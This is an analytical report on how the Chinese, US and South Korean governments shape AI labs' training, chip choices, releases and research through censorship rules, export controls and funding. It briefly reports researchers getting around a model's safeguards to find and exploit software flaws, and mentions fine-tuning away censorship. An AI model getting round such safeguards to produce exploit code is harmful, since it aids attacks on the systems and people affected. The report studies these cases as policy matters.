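These rules affect the choice of data and the fine-tuning, but probably not the network's design. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 fine-tuned to answer questions the original avoided. Perplexity used about 40,000 prompts on some 300 censored topics, and reported that the model's reasoning ability was unaffected. If a rival can remove the censorship by fine-tuning a finished model, the original lab can presumably add it the same way.

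Labs working under the same rules produce models that behave differently. Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu, two political scientists, asked four Chinese and five American models 145 politically sensitive questions, 100 times each. DeepSeek's model refused 36 percent of them and Baidu's 32 percent, while OpenAI's and Meta's refused less than 3 percent. CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025 and found heavy censorship in Chinese but relatively little in English, Spanish and Arabic. Moonshot may have applied the rules mainly where Chinese users would notice. An independent developer who tests how freely models discuss politics found that DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1 was stricter about criticism of the Chinese government than its earlier models. Regulators might have demanded this, or DeepSeek may have become more careful after it became famous.

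For a chatbot that serves the Chinese public, the registration and tests are binding orders about what a lab builds, the top step of the scale, but the lab must work out how to comply. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek used Claude to find answers that would get past censors. If true, this suggests that compliance takes considerable work.

Beijing seems to demand much less testing for the dangers that worry American labs most. People close to the regulators told Graylin that, in practice, safety means security and control of information. Labs followed the rules and found them burdensome, but gave little attention to losing control of a model. Triolo, who was at the same conference, was more hopeful. He thought the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory had become good at testing advanced models for dangerous behaviour, though he found little public evidence that it could legally demand access to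 an unreleased model from Alibaba or DeepSeek. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that a planning official said in early November that China intended to build security measures into the development process.

### Pressure to buy Huawei chips

Chinese labs would rather train on Nvidia chips. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that everyone he met was held back by a shortage of them and would buy more. The government is pressing the labs to use Huawei's Ascend chips instead, so their choice of chips is a good test of who decides.

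Labs without many users told Lambert that they bought Huawei chips because they had been told to, but didn't use them. His account, from the automatic transcript of his conversation with Shao, doesn't identify who told them to. Labs with many users did run their models on Huawei hardware, and he heard that this worked well. If he's right, official pressure can change what a lab buys without changing how it trains its models.

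In August 2025 the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips after R1's success. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek never completed a successful training run on the chips. It went back to Nvidia for training and kept Huawei's chips for running the model, and the trouble delayed its next release. DeepSeek evidently lost months of work by following the authorities' encouragement, but it was still free to change its mind.

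The pressure has since become more formal. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. Two months later, Reuters reported that new state-funded data centres had to use only domestic AI chips, and that projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove any foreign ones. Business Today's *Can DeepSeek’s Huawei powered V4 dent Nvidia’s $5 trillion dominance?* mentions reported quotas for local chips and requirements to pair foreign hardware with domestic alternatives.

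These measures range from encouragement to control of inputs. The owner of a state-funded data centre must obey an order to use domestic chips, but a lab can still train on Nvidia chips that it rents abroad. Chinese chipmakers now hold 41 percent of the domestic market for AI accelerators, according to figures from the research company IDC reported in The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. American export controls must explain part of that share, since Chinese buyers can't get Nvidia's best chips at home.

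#### What DeepSeek V4 ran on

DeepSeek V4, released in April 2026, has become the main example in arguments about Chinese chips, partly because people confuse running a model on those chips with training one on them. According to Business Today, DeepSeek optimised V4 for Huawei's chips, and Huawei announced support for the model shortly after its release. Both steps mostly concern running a finished model. Lambert told Shao he didn't believe DeepSeek had trained V4 on Huawei chips. He said labs had trained only tiny models on them.

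In June a cluster of about 1,000 Ascend 910C chips did handle post-training for the 1.6-trillion-parameter version of V4. But James (2026) reported in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* that a team led by Huawei did this work, and that the government of Shenzhen, Huawei's home city, announced it. Post-training takes far less computation than pretraining. Feng (2026) noted in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* that Chinese chips run models well but still struggle with training.

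The best public evidence about the original training comes from the weights. In November, the researcher Will DePue published an analysis, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. Training starts from random-looking numbers. Software generates them from a single seed value, and a chip's processing units write them in parallel. The number of units affects where each value goes. Kasanmascheff gives a simplified example in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*. If there are 48 units, the first one fills positions 1, 49 and 97, and if there are 40, it fills positions 1, 41 and 81.

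Some of a model's starting values survive training, such as those for symbols that never appeared in the text. DePue recovered the seed for V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model, and used it to generate starting values on a Blackwell B300, a recent Nvidia chip that the United States doesn't allow Nvidia to sell to China. The results exactly matched 445 of the 469 rows of values he had selected. An older Nvidia H100 reproduced the surviving values in DeepSeek-V3 but not those in V4-Flash.

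This is strong evidence that DeepSeek had access to a Blackwell chip when it created V4-Flash. It is weaker evidence about which chips DeepSeek used for training, because a lab could generate the starting values on one machine and train on others, though a lab that planned to train on Huawei chips would have little reason to generate them on Nvidia's. For the larger V4, a specially configured AMD chip could also have produced the pattern. The weights don't show where the chips were.

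Other labs are also experimenting with Ascend. Zhipu trained a version of GLM-5.2 on it, according to Triolo in Graylin and colleagues. He expects Moonshot and Alibaba to move smaller jobs to Huawei hardware first and keep major pretraining on Nvidia as long as they can. DeepSeek may go further and reportedly plans to train its V5 model on Ascend, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), citing a report by the Chinese outlet STAR Market Daily based on several industry sources. If DeepSeek succeeds, domestic chips will start to affect model architecture more directly, since labs adapt their designs to the chips they train on.

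### Open weights and the October draft

In July 2026 Chinese lab leaders told Graylin that they faced no government pressure to close their weights, and they called Alibaba's decision to keep some models closed a business choice. But earlier that month, Reuters had reported that officials were considering limits on overseas access to China's best models and had discussed them with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. The report, which The Straits Times carried as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), also mentioned concern about American models such as Anthropic's Mythos.

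Graylin and colleagues offer three ways to reconcile this: the labs hadn't been told, officials disagreed among themselves, or the planned limits were narrower than a general move to closed weights. The first can't be true of the companies that attended the meetings. The leaders also had a commercial reason to play down the risk, since foreign developers might avoid a model family that Beijing could soon close.

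A draft published on 16 October supports the third explanation. The commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of controlled exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that companies would need a licence to export the weights, source code, architecture design or training methods of a model that meets any one of these tests:

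- training took at least 10²⁶ operations
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks in the global top ten on any of several measures, such as overall performance, usage, safety or training efficiency.

The draft leaves a lot of room for open models. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), technology that is already public is exempt, and releases of open-source technology may qualify for automatic authorisation. Foreign customers could also use a restricted model through an app or over the internet without an export licence. Putting the model on infrastructure abroad would count as an export, but a Chinese provider using its own overseas machines could qualify for an automatic licence, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

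Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026) describes the procedure as "immediate approval upon filing". If it works that way, open release would barely change, but the ministry would know about each release in advance and could later stop approving some. A lab could avoid this uncertainty by keeping the weights private and selling access, so the draft slightly favours closed models even though it praises open ones.

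The licence requirement was still a proposal at the beginning of December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), but a temporary duty to register exports of the listed technologies took effect on 16 October. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-sourcing. Registration is binding, but companies only have to report what they are doing. The licence rule would be on the top step of the scale, because it would let the government decide whether a lab releases a model abroad.

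#### Could the draft change model design?

The parameter limit is the part most likely to affect architecture. DeepSeek's V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations to pretrain, roughly a tenth of the computation limit, but its 1.6 trillion parameters are 80 percent of the parameter limit. Mixture-of-experts models, which Chinese labs favour, will usually reach the parameter limit first. ChinaTalk points out that a lab could avoid the limit by building a model with slightly fewer than 2 trillion parameters.

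Doing so would probably require more computing power, since in Moonshot's tests for K2 a model with fewer experts in total needed more computation to reach the same loss. A strong model could also still need a licence because it ranked in the top ten. If licences for open models really are automatic, few labs would accept a worse design to avoid the paperwork. Alibaba announced plans in September for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, but that was before the draft, so the plans don't show how Alibaba will respond to it.

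The draft could affect training data too. In *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) explains that a model would also need a licence if it was trained on "important data", meaning data that could harm national security or the economy if leaked. This would apply even if the data never left China. One exemption covers models that meet several other conditions and whose training data is no more than 0.1 percent important data. If regulators measure that share in tokens, a lab that trains on 33 trillion tokens could include up to 33 billion tokens of important data.

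The draft would ban exports of AI tools that write malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Some labs have already changed their models' cyber abilities. Ding and Anderson report that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot are worse at attacking computer systems and better at defending them. Tencent removed some cyber functions from Hy4 before releasing it in November, and Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

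The timing suggests that the draft contributed, but the labs had other reasons. In October the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models would soon be able to do real harm. Zhipu had reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 before publishing its weights in August, two months before the draft. American labs are restricting the same abilities, though no export ban forced them to.

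### Permission to travel

Beijing also restricts foreign travel by some of the labs' staff. In May 2026 Bloomberg, citing anonymous sources, reported that top AI professionals at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval before travelling abroad (republished by the Straits Times as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*). Officials chose whom to restrict based on their importance to the country, as well as their rank and employer. China has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists and executives of state companies, but extending this to private firms was unusual.

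The travel limits have become stricter. In 2025 the authorities reportedly only advised AI leaders to avoid the United States. By September 2026 the spouses and children of some executives also needed approval to travel, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). New rules for enforcing exit bans took effect the same month and cover possible violations of industrial and technological security.

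Travel permits are a way to control a lab's inputs, because they affect who can carry knowledge in and out. Nobody has reported officials using them to change a model's design. Fewer trips abroad mean fewer chances to trade know-how with foreign researchers. The policy could also backfire, since engineers who want an international career may leave before they become important enough to need permission.

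US visa rules also make contact harder. Lambert told Shao that Chinese researchers can hardly enter the United States because visas are so complicated to get, while he and his companions had little trouble entering China. If neither government changes course, more of the contact between American and Chinese labs will depend on Americans visiting Chinese offices and talking to the people they are allowed to meet.

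### How Washington shapes Chinese designs

The clearest foreign influence on Chinese engineering is the American ban on selling China the best AI chips. After the October 2022 controls, Nvidia made the H800 for the Chinese market. H800s in the same machine could exchange data at 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 for the H100. Washington banned the H800 a year later, but DeepSeek had enough to train V3 on 2,048 of them.

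*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) describes how DeepSeek's engineers adapted to the American rules. Many labs split each layer's calculations across several chips, which then have to exchange results constantly. DeepSeek avoided this when it trained V3 because the H800's links were too slow. That choice follows directly from the rules, but it concerns how the lab trained the network, not the network's design.

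DeepSeek also designed V3's mixture of experts around slow connections between machines. During training, each layer's 256 experts were spread across eight machines, 32 to a machine. Each token was processed by eight experts, which could have been on eight different machines, so DeepSeek's router picks experts from at most four. Once a token reaches a machine, the chips there can pass it along over their faster internal links. If the router picked experts at random without the limit, each token would go to 5.3 machines on average, so the limit reduces traffic between machines by about a quarter or more.

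The four-machine limit is an architectural choice DeepSeek made for its H800 cluster, but the export controls only partly explain it. The controls slowed the links inside each machine, while the limit reduces traffic between machines, so a lab with H100s would have had a similar reason to adopt it. American labs also like efficient designs, since computing power is expensive everywhere. Export controls probably made Chinese labs adopt such designs sooner and take them further, as MiniMax's founder suggested when he linked M4's attention method to the shortage.

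Scarce chips also affect which designs a lab can risk and how big a model it can serve. One Chinese lab told Lambert how long its pretraining run had taken. The length shocked him, and he thought a failure might have endangered the company. A lab with a small cluster has to train for longer, so it can't risk an untested design. Lambert also told Shao that a Chinese lab could train a 2.5-trillion-parameter model but would barely be able to serve it, because it lacked Nvidia's newest racks of linked chips. Two months later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has more than 2 trillion parameters. Unemployment Labs linked K3 to Blackwell hardware, though an AMD chip is also possible.

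Much of this hardware is probably outside China. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese labs still train their best models mostly on Blackwell-class chips that they access through offshore partners. Washington has restricted this access since 19 November 2026 by requiring a licence for advanced AI chips in overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains. Like the earlier chip rules, this requirement controls the labs' inputs.

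Its effect could still be larger than that of any order Beijing has given about architecture. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses these chips entirely. A lab in that position would have to waste fewer training runs, economise even more on computation or learn to train on Huawei's Ascend chips. Beijing has been pressing for that last option since at least 2025, so if DeepSeek does train V5 on Ascend, it will be hard to tell which government's actions led to the decision.

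## Do the United States and South Korea set technical direction?

Both governments influence their labs' technical work, but there is no public sign that either has prescribed an architecture. In June 2026 the US government forced two Anthropic models off the market, and later that month OpenAI delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6 at officials' request. South Korea intervenes more directly in how companies train models. In January it dropped Naver, one of the country's largest technology companies, from a national programme because part of its model came from Alibaba.

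American officials have used purchase conditions, binding orders and informal requests. A lab that rejects a purchase condition loses a customer, and one that defies an order faces penalties. Refusing a request carries no formal penalty, though it may provoke an order.

### Conditions on what Washington buys

In July 2025 President Trump signed "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", an order that allows federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and politically neutral. Truthfulness includes admitting uncertainty, and neutrality means that developers don't deliberately build partisan judgments into the answers. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke these terms, the vendor must pay for removing the model.

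The order binds agencies and affects labs only through their contracts. Vendors can comply by disclosing documents such as test results or the standing instructions they give a model, and agencies are supposed to avoid asking for model weights. OpenAI published a test of political bias that October and Anthropic published one in November, but both had commercial reasons to do so anyway. A US lab could tune one version for the government and leave its public model unchanged, whereas China's content rules cover any chatbot offered to the public.

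Labs already make such versions. Anthropic adjusted one, called Claude Gov, to accept documents with classified markings, which its public Claude might refuse to handle, according to Hindustan Times' *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models*. Here a customer changed how a lab fine-tunes a model without any order or dispute.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about how the military could use Claude. In early 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Officials threatened to cancel its contract, label the company a supply-chain risk, and force it to remove the limits under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct private industry. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, replied that the last two threats were contradictory,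 because one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential.

Anthropic didn't give in. In February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon went ahead with the designation, which restricts its contractors' use of Claude. OpenAI quickly reached its own agreement for classified work. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the president's order and the designation. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under a different law. Later that month, Reuters' *US security agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026) relayed Axios's claim that the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, was using Anthropic's new Mythos Preview model. Reuters could not confirm this.

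Losing a contract is an ordinary business risk, but a supply-chain designation can also drive away a lab's other customers. The Pentagon was therefore punishing Anthropic as well as choosing a different supplier. If officials had used the Defense Production Act, as they had threatened, they would have directly ordered what a lab supplies. Anthropic might have had to retrain Claude, because labs build some limits into a model and put others only in the contract. But the dispute was about safeguards and permitted uses, and nothing known about it concerned the network's design.

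### An order that took two models off sale

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Amodei a letter placing both models under export controls. According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence to give access to anyone abroad or to any foreigner in the United States, and faced penalties for not complying. An official told Axios that the administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

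The restriction covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the restriction as the first known use of its kind of US export-control powers.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if the result is right, the order removed a model over something that products from Anthropic's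 competitors could also do.

To settle the matter, Anthropic trained a better classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous requests. The company said the new classifier stopped the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day, 19 days after the order.

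The order was about release, and Anthropic responded by changing a safeguard. That safeguard, a classifier, runs alongside Claude, so the company didn't have to redesign Claude's network.

The order also came only ten days after Trump signed a much milder one. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) does not allow its section on new models to be used to create a mandatory licensing system. But it left agencies' existing legal powers in place, and the Commerce Department used one of them against Anthropic.

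### The request to stagger GPT-5.6

Later in June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at first, as Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported. The offices were worried about the model's hacking ability. The request had no legal force, but OpenAI agreed and opened a preview to about 20 companies on 26 June.

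Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the list of partners. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had told the government which partners were taking part, while Axios reported in *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) that the government had approved their participation. OpenAI added that this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them.

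The White House cleared a wider release for 9 July, according to *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026). OpenAI's limited preview therefore lasted 13 days, compared with the 19 days that two Anthropic models were unavailable under a binding order. OpenAI had just seen this happen to its main rival, so it had good reason to take a nonbinding request seriously. But fear of a similar order can't fully explain its cooperation, because a source told Axios that OpenAI had begun working with officials on the release before the order against Anthropic.

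### A voluntary system with secret rules

The June executive order set up a more regular process. The director of the NSA decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners, and choose those partners together with officials. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's restricted release went beyond this framework. The order provides for choosing partners jointly, but not for delaying a wider launch until the White House clears it.

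Thirty days is about a third of the 93-day lead over open-weight models that Raschka measured. A review would shorten a lab's lead by much less if it took place while the lab was still doing its own tests.

The White House discussed the finished framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but has not published it. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that this gives the government a useful head start on new hacking and defence capabilities, and that nobody can truly certify a model as safe yet. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether officials treat rival labs equally. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, calls the result a de facto licensing system and notes that the public doesn't know which models it covers.

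A White House official denied to CNBC that the government approves or rejects releases, and said companies still decide when and how widely to release their models. But VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. He gives no names or dates. Both accounts could be technically true if officials object and the labs then formally decide to wait. Without the rules or a list of the models, there is no way to tell how voluntary the system is.

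The framework may also influence whether labs publish weights. The White House told developers that open-weight models would be exempt from the testing programme, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*. The exemption is odd for security, since a lab can't recall published weights. It gives American labs a small incentive to publish, and China's October draft slightly discourages Chinese labs from doing so, but the revenue at stake will probably matter more in both cases.

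The US Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns companies that take part in these reviews to expect more probing questions from officials about architecture and training data. Such questions are still far from telling a lab how to build its models.

### The request to pause cryptography research

The NSA may have come closer to setting research direction. In December 2026 several outlets reported that it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause some research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online communication secret. VandeHei said that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. Intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work. It is unclear whether all the labs paused.

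HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, citing the Financial Times, describes a narrower request, under which the labs would do such research only in tightly defined teams that coordinated closely with the NSA. A lab that moved its work into such a team would have met this request but not the one VandeHei describes.

In their joint statement of 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic didn't mention the request or announce a pause. They wrote that they had separately found weaknesses in widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the government. They said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Companies that had fully accepted a pause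 would be unlikely to endorse that argument in public.

Still, the statement doesn't rule out a private pause. The labs said they were adding safeguards so that their models, including internal ones, wouldn't help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Depending on who is exempt, these could limit the labs' own research. The labs had also consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, so officials had some influence over what they published.

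The evidence for the request comes from unnamed sources, but several outlets reported it, and no report describes a legal order. If the labs did stop, the US government changed the research direction of at least two frontier labs just by asking. Nobody has reported a comparable request from the Chinese government to a Chinese lab, but such a request would be less likely to become public.

### Labs that ask for binding rules

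Several proposals in Congress would require AI models to be tested before release. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act would require evaluations of certain models before deployment. Infocom reports that the FRONTIER Act would make labs submit new models to independent evaluators. In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were preparing a bill to let the commerce secretary subject new models to safety tests before release. OpenAI reportedly supports the FRONTIER Act and the senators' plan.

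Anthropic wants binding rules too. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to airplanes, which can't enter service until they pass safety tests. He proposes that outside testers check models trained with more than a certain amount of computation for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. He also wants protections against arbitrary decisions and political favouritism.

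Anthropic therefore objected that the letter containing the June order gave no specific details of the security concern, that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a flaw, and that there was no clear process. Its complaint was not that the government had blocked a release. A lab that expects the government to intervene anyway can benefit from a law that specifies what it must do and also applies to its rivals.

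Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, has argued that calls for stricter safety could help the leading labs protect their position by letting them write the rules. Those rules could still be good, but the labs' self-interest is a reason for Congress not to let them choose the threshold or the testers.

As described, these proposals call for testing finished models and don't prescribe how to build them, but they could still affect architecture indirectly. For example, if testers relied on reading a model's written reasoning, a lab would have a reason to avoid designs that reason in numbers instead of words.

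### South Korea's rule on training from scratch

South Korea's government announced its Independent AI Foundation Model project in June 2025, according to SemiAnalysis. The project aims to reduce the country's dependence on foreign AI. Fifteen teams applied, and the science ministry chose five, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, the game company NC's AI business and LG AI Research, according to Inven Global's *Naver Cloud, UpStage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research*. The government supplies computing power to selected teams and eliminates some of them after each evaluation.

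The teams have to show that their models are independent. The ministry explained in The Asia Business Daily that a team may use open-source material but must prove that it reset the weights and retrained them on its own data. Resetting the weights means replacing the values from another developer's training with fresh starting values. A team could therefore copy a published network design, such as DeepSeek's latent attention, as long as it trained the network itself.

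Two disputes in January 2026 tested this rule. First, the head of Sionic AI, another Korean startup, accused Upstage of building its model on one of Zhipu's. He pointed to very similar patterns in the two models' normalisation weights, which scale the signals inside a network. But these weights usually start at 1 and stay positive, so they look alike even in unrelated models. The similarity of two independent sets with mean m and standard deviation s is about

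cosine similarity = m² / (m² + s²)

If the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.1, the result is 1 / 1.01, or about 0.99, where the maximum is 1. Upstage showed its training records publicly, and the accuser apologised. The comparison of Huawei's model with Alibaba's may have the same weakness.

The complaint about Naver was better founded. Its model, HyperCLOVA X Seed 32B Think, contained a vision encoder from Alibaba's Qwen, as AJP's *Naver's sovereign AI plan questioned over use of China's open-source technology* reported on 8 January. A vision encoder turns an image into numbers that a language model can process. Naver admitted using Qwen's encoder but told the ministry that it also had its own.

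#### Who was eliminated, and why

On 15 January the ministry eliminated both Naver Cloud and NC AI, though it had planned to remove only one team. NC AI failed on its scores. Naver's scores were high enough to advance, according to Venture Square, but the ministry ruled that its model failed the independence standard on technical, policy and ethical grounds. The technical problem was that Naver had used Qwen's encoder weights without changing them.

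LG AI Research came first, and SK Telecom and Upstage also advanced. The ministry planned to add one new team, but Naver said it accepted the decision and wasn't considering another bid, according to Digital Today.

The ministry didn't publish each team's scores on the individual criteria, so the public can't check how it weighed independence against quality. But its stated reason for removing Naver was the way the company built its model, not the model's performance.

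#### Is the rule sensible?

South Korea requires labs that receive state support to train their own weights. Chinese labs usually do much the same by choice, even when they copy a design. Under the Korean rule, the state funds work that others have already done, but more Korean engineers learn to train a large model from the beginning.

The ministry also wants models to be free from external control, according to Bizhankook. A downloaded encoder carries little risk of such control, since Alibaba can't switch it off. But Naver couldn't count on getting the next version, and that worry has grown since January because Alibaba has kept its newest flagship model closed and Beijing has proposed export licences for strong models.

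The government applies its standard of independence selectively, though. After it rejected Naver's model over a Chinese encoder, a Naver-led group won a separate government project in September to build a cybersecurity model, with access to up to 256 chips from the American company Nvidia, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud consortium to develop sovereign AI model for cybersecurity* (2026). The government may consider chips too hard to replace, while Korean companies can train an encoder themselves.

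The rule binds only teams that want the state's computing power, so Naver could still sell its model and train another one the same way after the January decision. Teams in the programme must follow it, though, which makes it the clearest case in any of the three countries of a government setting a binding requirement for how a company trains its weights.

### Which decisions does each government touch?

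| Decision | China | United States | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | No known order | No known order | No known order |
| Training and fine-tuning | Binding rules on data and answers for public chatbots | Conditions on models the government buys | Own weights required for state support |
| Research direction | General encouragement | Reported request to pause some cryptography work | A contest to build national models |
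| Safety testing | Compulsory tests, mainly of content | Voluntary government review | Not a known reason for the January eliminations |
| Release | Registration of public chatbots, proposed licences for exports | Requests and one temporary binding order | No known case |

The US government, like China's, directs its country's AI labs, at least on model releases. It has blocked or delayed models mainly because of their hacking ability, while China's rules for public chatbots mostly cover what they may say. The two governments' approaches may be moving closer, since China's proposed export rules also cover AI tools for cyberattacks.

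There is too little evidence to show which government intervenes more often. American cases became public because officials talked to reporters and the companies objected in print. A Chinese lab that received a similar request would have much less to gain by publicising it. The list of American requests may therefore be longer partly because they are much easier to find out about.

There is better evidence about who decides model architecture in China than in the United States, because Chinese labs publish their designs. The leading American labs keep theirs secret, and the NSA tests their models by classified methods. The lack of any known government order on architecture is therefore weaker evidence that the US government doesn't direct it, though it's hard to see why American officials would care how many experts a model uses.

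South Korea is difficult to compare with either country. Its rule requiring training from scratch applied to five teams, none of them a frontier lab. One evaluation can't show whether the rule produced better models or better engineers. To find that out, the ministry would have to compare these teams with similar teams allowed to start from Qwen.

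## How much support do governments give, and what does it change?

Governments appear to pay directly for only a small part of the leading labs' research. Chinese public money reaches labs mainly through investment, purchases and cheaper computing, while American support is mostly tax relief and spending on chips. The most reliable evidence comes from the audited accounts of one company, Zhipu. The evidence for other labs is mostly press reports and visitors' impressions.

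### Why nobody has a single total

Lambert wrote in Interconnects that Chinese government aid is "real, but unclear how big". He wondered whether it went beyond easier permits to help with recruiting staff or even smuggling chips. It would be hard to estimate the amount more precisely from interviews, because a faster permit has no price, each level of government offers something different, and a lab has little reason to describe a deal that it may want to repeat in another city.

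Even a complete list of deals wouldn't produce a meaningful total, because 100 million yuan in one form can be worth far more to a lab than 100 million in another. One way to compare them is to subtract what the government gets in return:

support = amount the government provides − market value of what it receives

If a city provides 100 million yuan, the result depends on the form:

- As a grant with nothing owed in return, it is worth the full 100 million.
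- If the city buys shares at the price private investors pay, the support is zero, although the lab still gets the cash.
- If the city buys a service it needs at the normal price, the support is also zero.
- If it lends the money at 3 percent when a bank would charge 8, the lab saves 5 million a year.

Tax relief is worth whatever tax the lab would otherwise have paid, which is nothing in a year without profits.

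Other support reaches the labs through their suppliers. In July 2025 Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of computing vouchers, which cover part of companies' chip rental costs. That November the Financial Times reported that some local governments were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres that use Chinese chips. It also reported that these chips need 30 to 50 percent more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work. Even with electricity at half price, a data centre using them would therefore pay only 25 to 35 percent less than it would with Nvidia chips at full price. Much of the discount offsets the extra electricity used by the chips that Beijing wants companies to use.

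Estimates can also easily count the same money twice. If a data centre saves 100 million yuan on electricity and passes 60 million on to a lab through lower prices, adding the two benefits gives 160 million, though the government gave up only 100 million. This matters for labs that rent computing power. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* reports that MiniMax has no training cluster and rents from cloud companies in China and Singapore. Any government help with its suppliers' land or electricity would reach MiniMax as lower prices, which readers of its accounts could not tell apart from an ordinary discount.

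### Zhipu's grants

The *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* from Zhipu (registered as Knowledge Atlas Technology) reports research and development spending of 3,180 million yuan, more than four times the company's revenue of 724 million. The announcement has no separate line for government grants, but two other lines put a rough upper limit on them.

The first is other income, which would include grants the company has already earned, along with interest and various gains. The second is deferred income, where companies usually record grants they have received but not yet earned by doing the work. Zhipu's deferred income rose from 34.8 million yuan at the end of 2024 to 180.1 million a year later. Adding that increase to other income for 2025 gives about 160 million yuan. The table applies the same method to earlier years.

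| Million yuan | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other income | 10.0 | 19.3 | 14.8 |
| Increase in deferred income | 19.4 | 5.0 | 145.4 |
| Estimated ceiling on grants | 29.4 | 24.3 | 160.2 |
| As a share of research spending | 5.6% | 1.1% | 5.0% |
| As a share of revenue | 23.6% | 7.8% | 22.1% |

The estimate is probably too high for 2023 and 2024, when interest and gains from selling equipment made up much of the other income. It could also be too low, because accounting rules let a company subtract a grant from the expense it covers, in which case the grant appears in neither line. Almost all of the 2025 increase came in the second half of the year, so it may reflect one or two large awards.

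At Zhipu's 2025 spending rate, 160 million yuan would pay for about 18 days of research. It looks large next to Zhipu's revenue only because that revenue is so small compared with the company's spending.

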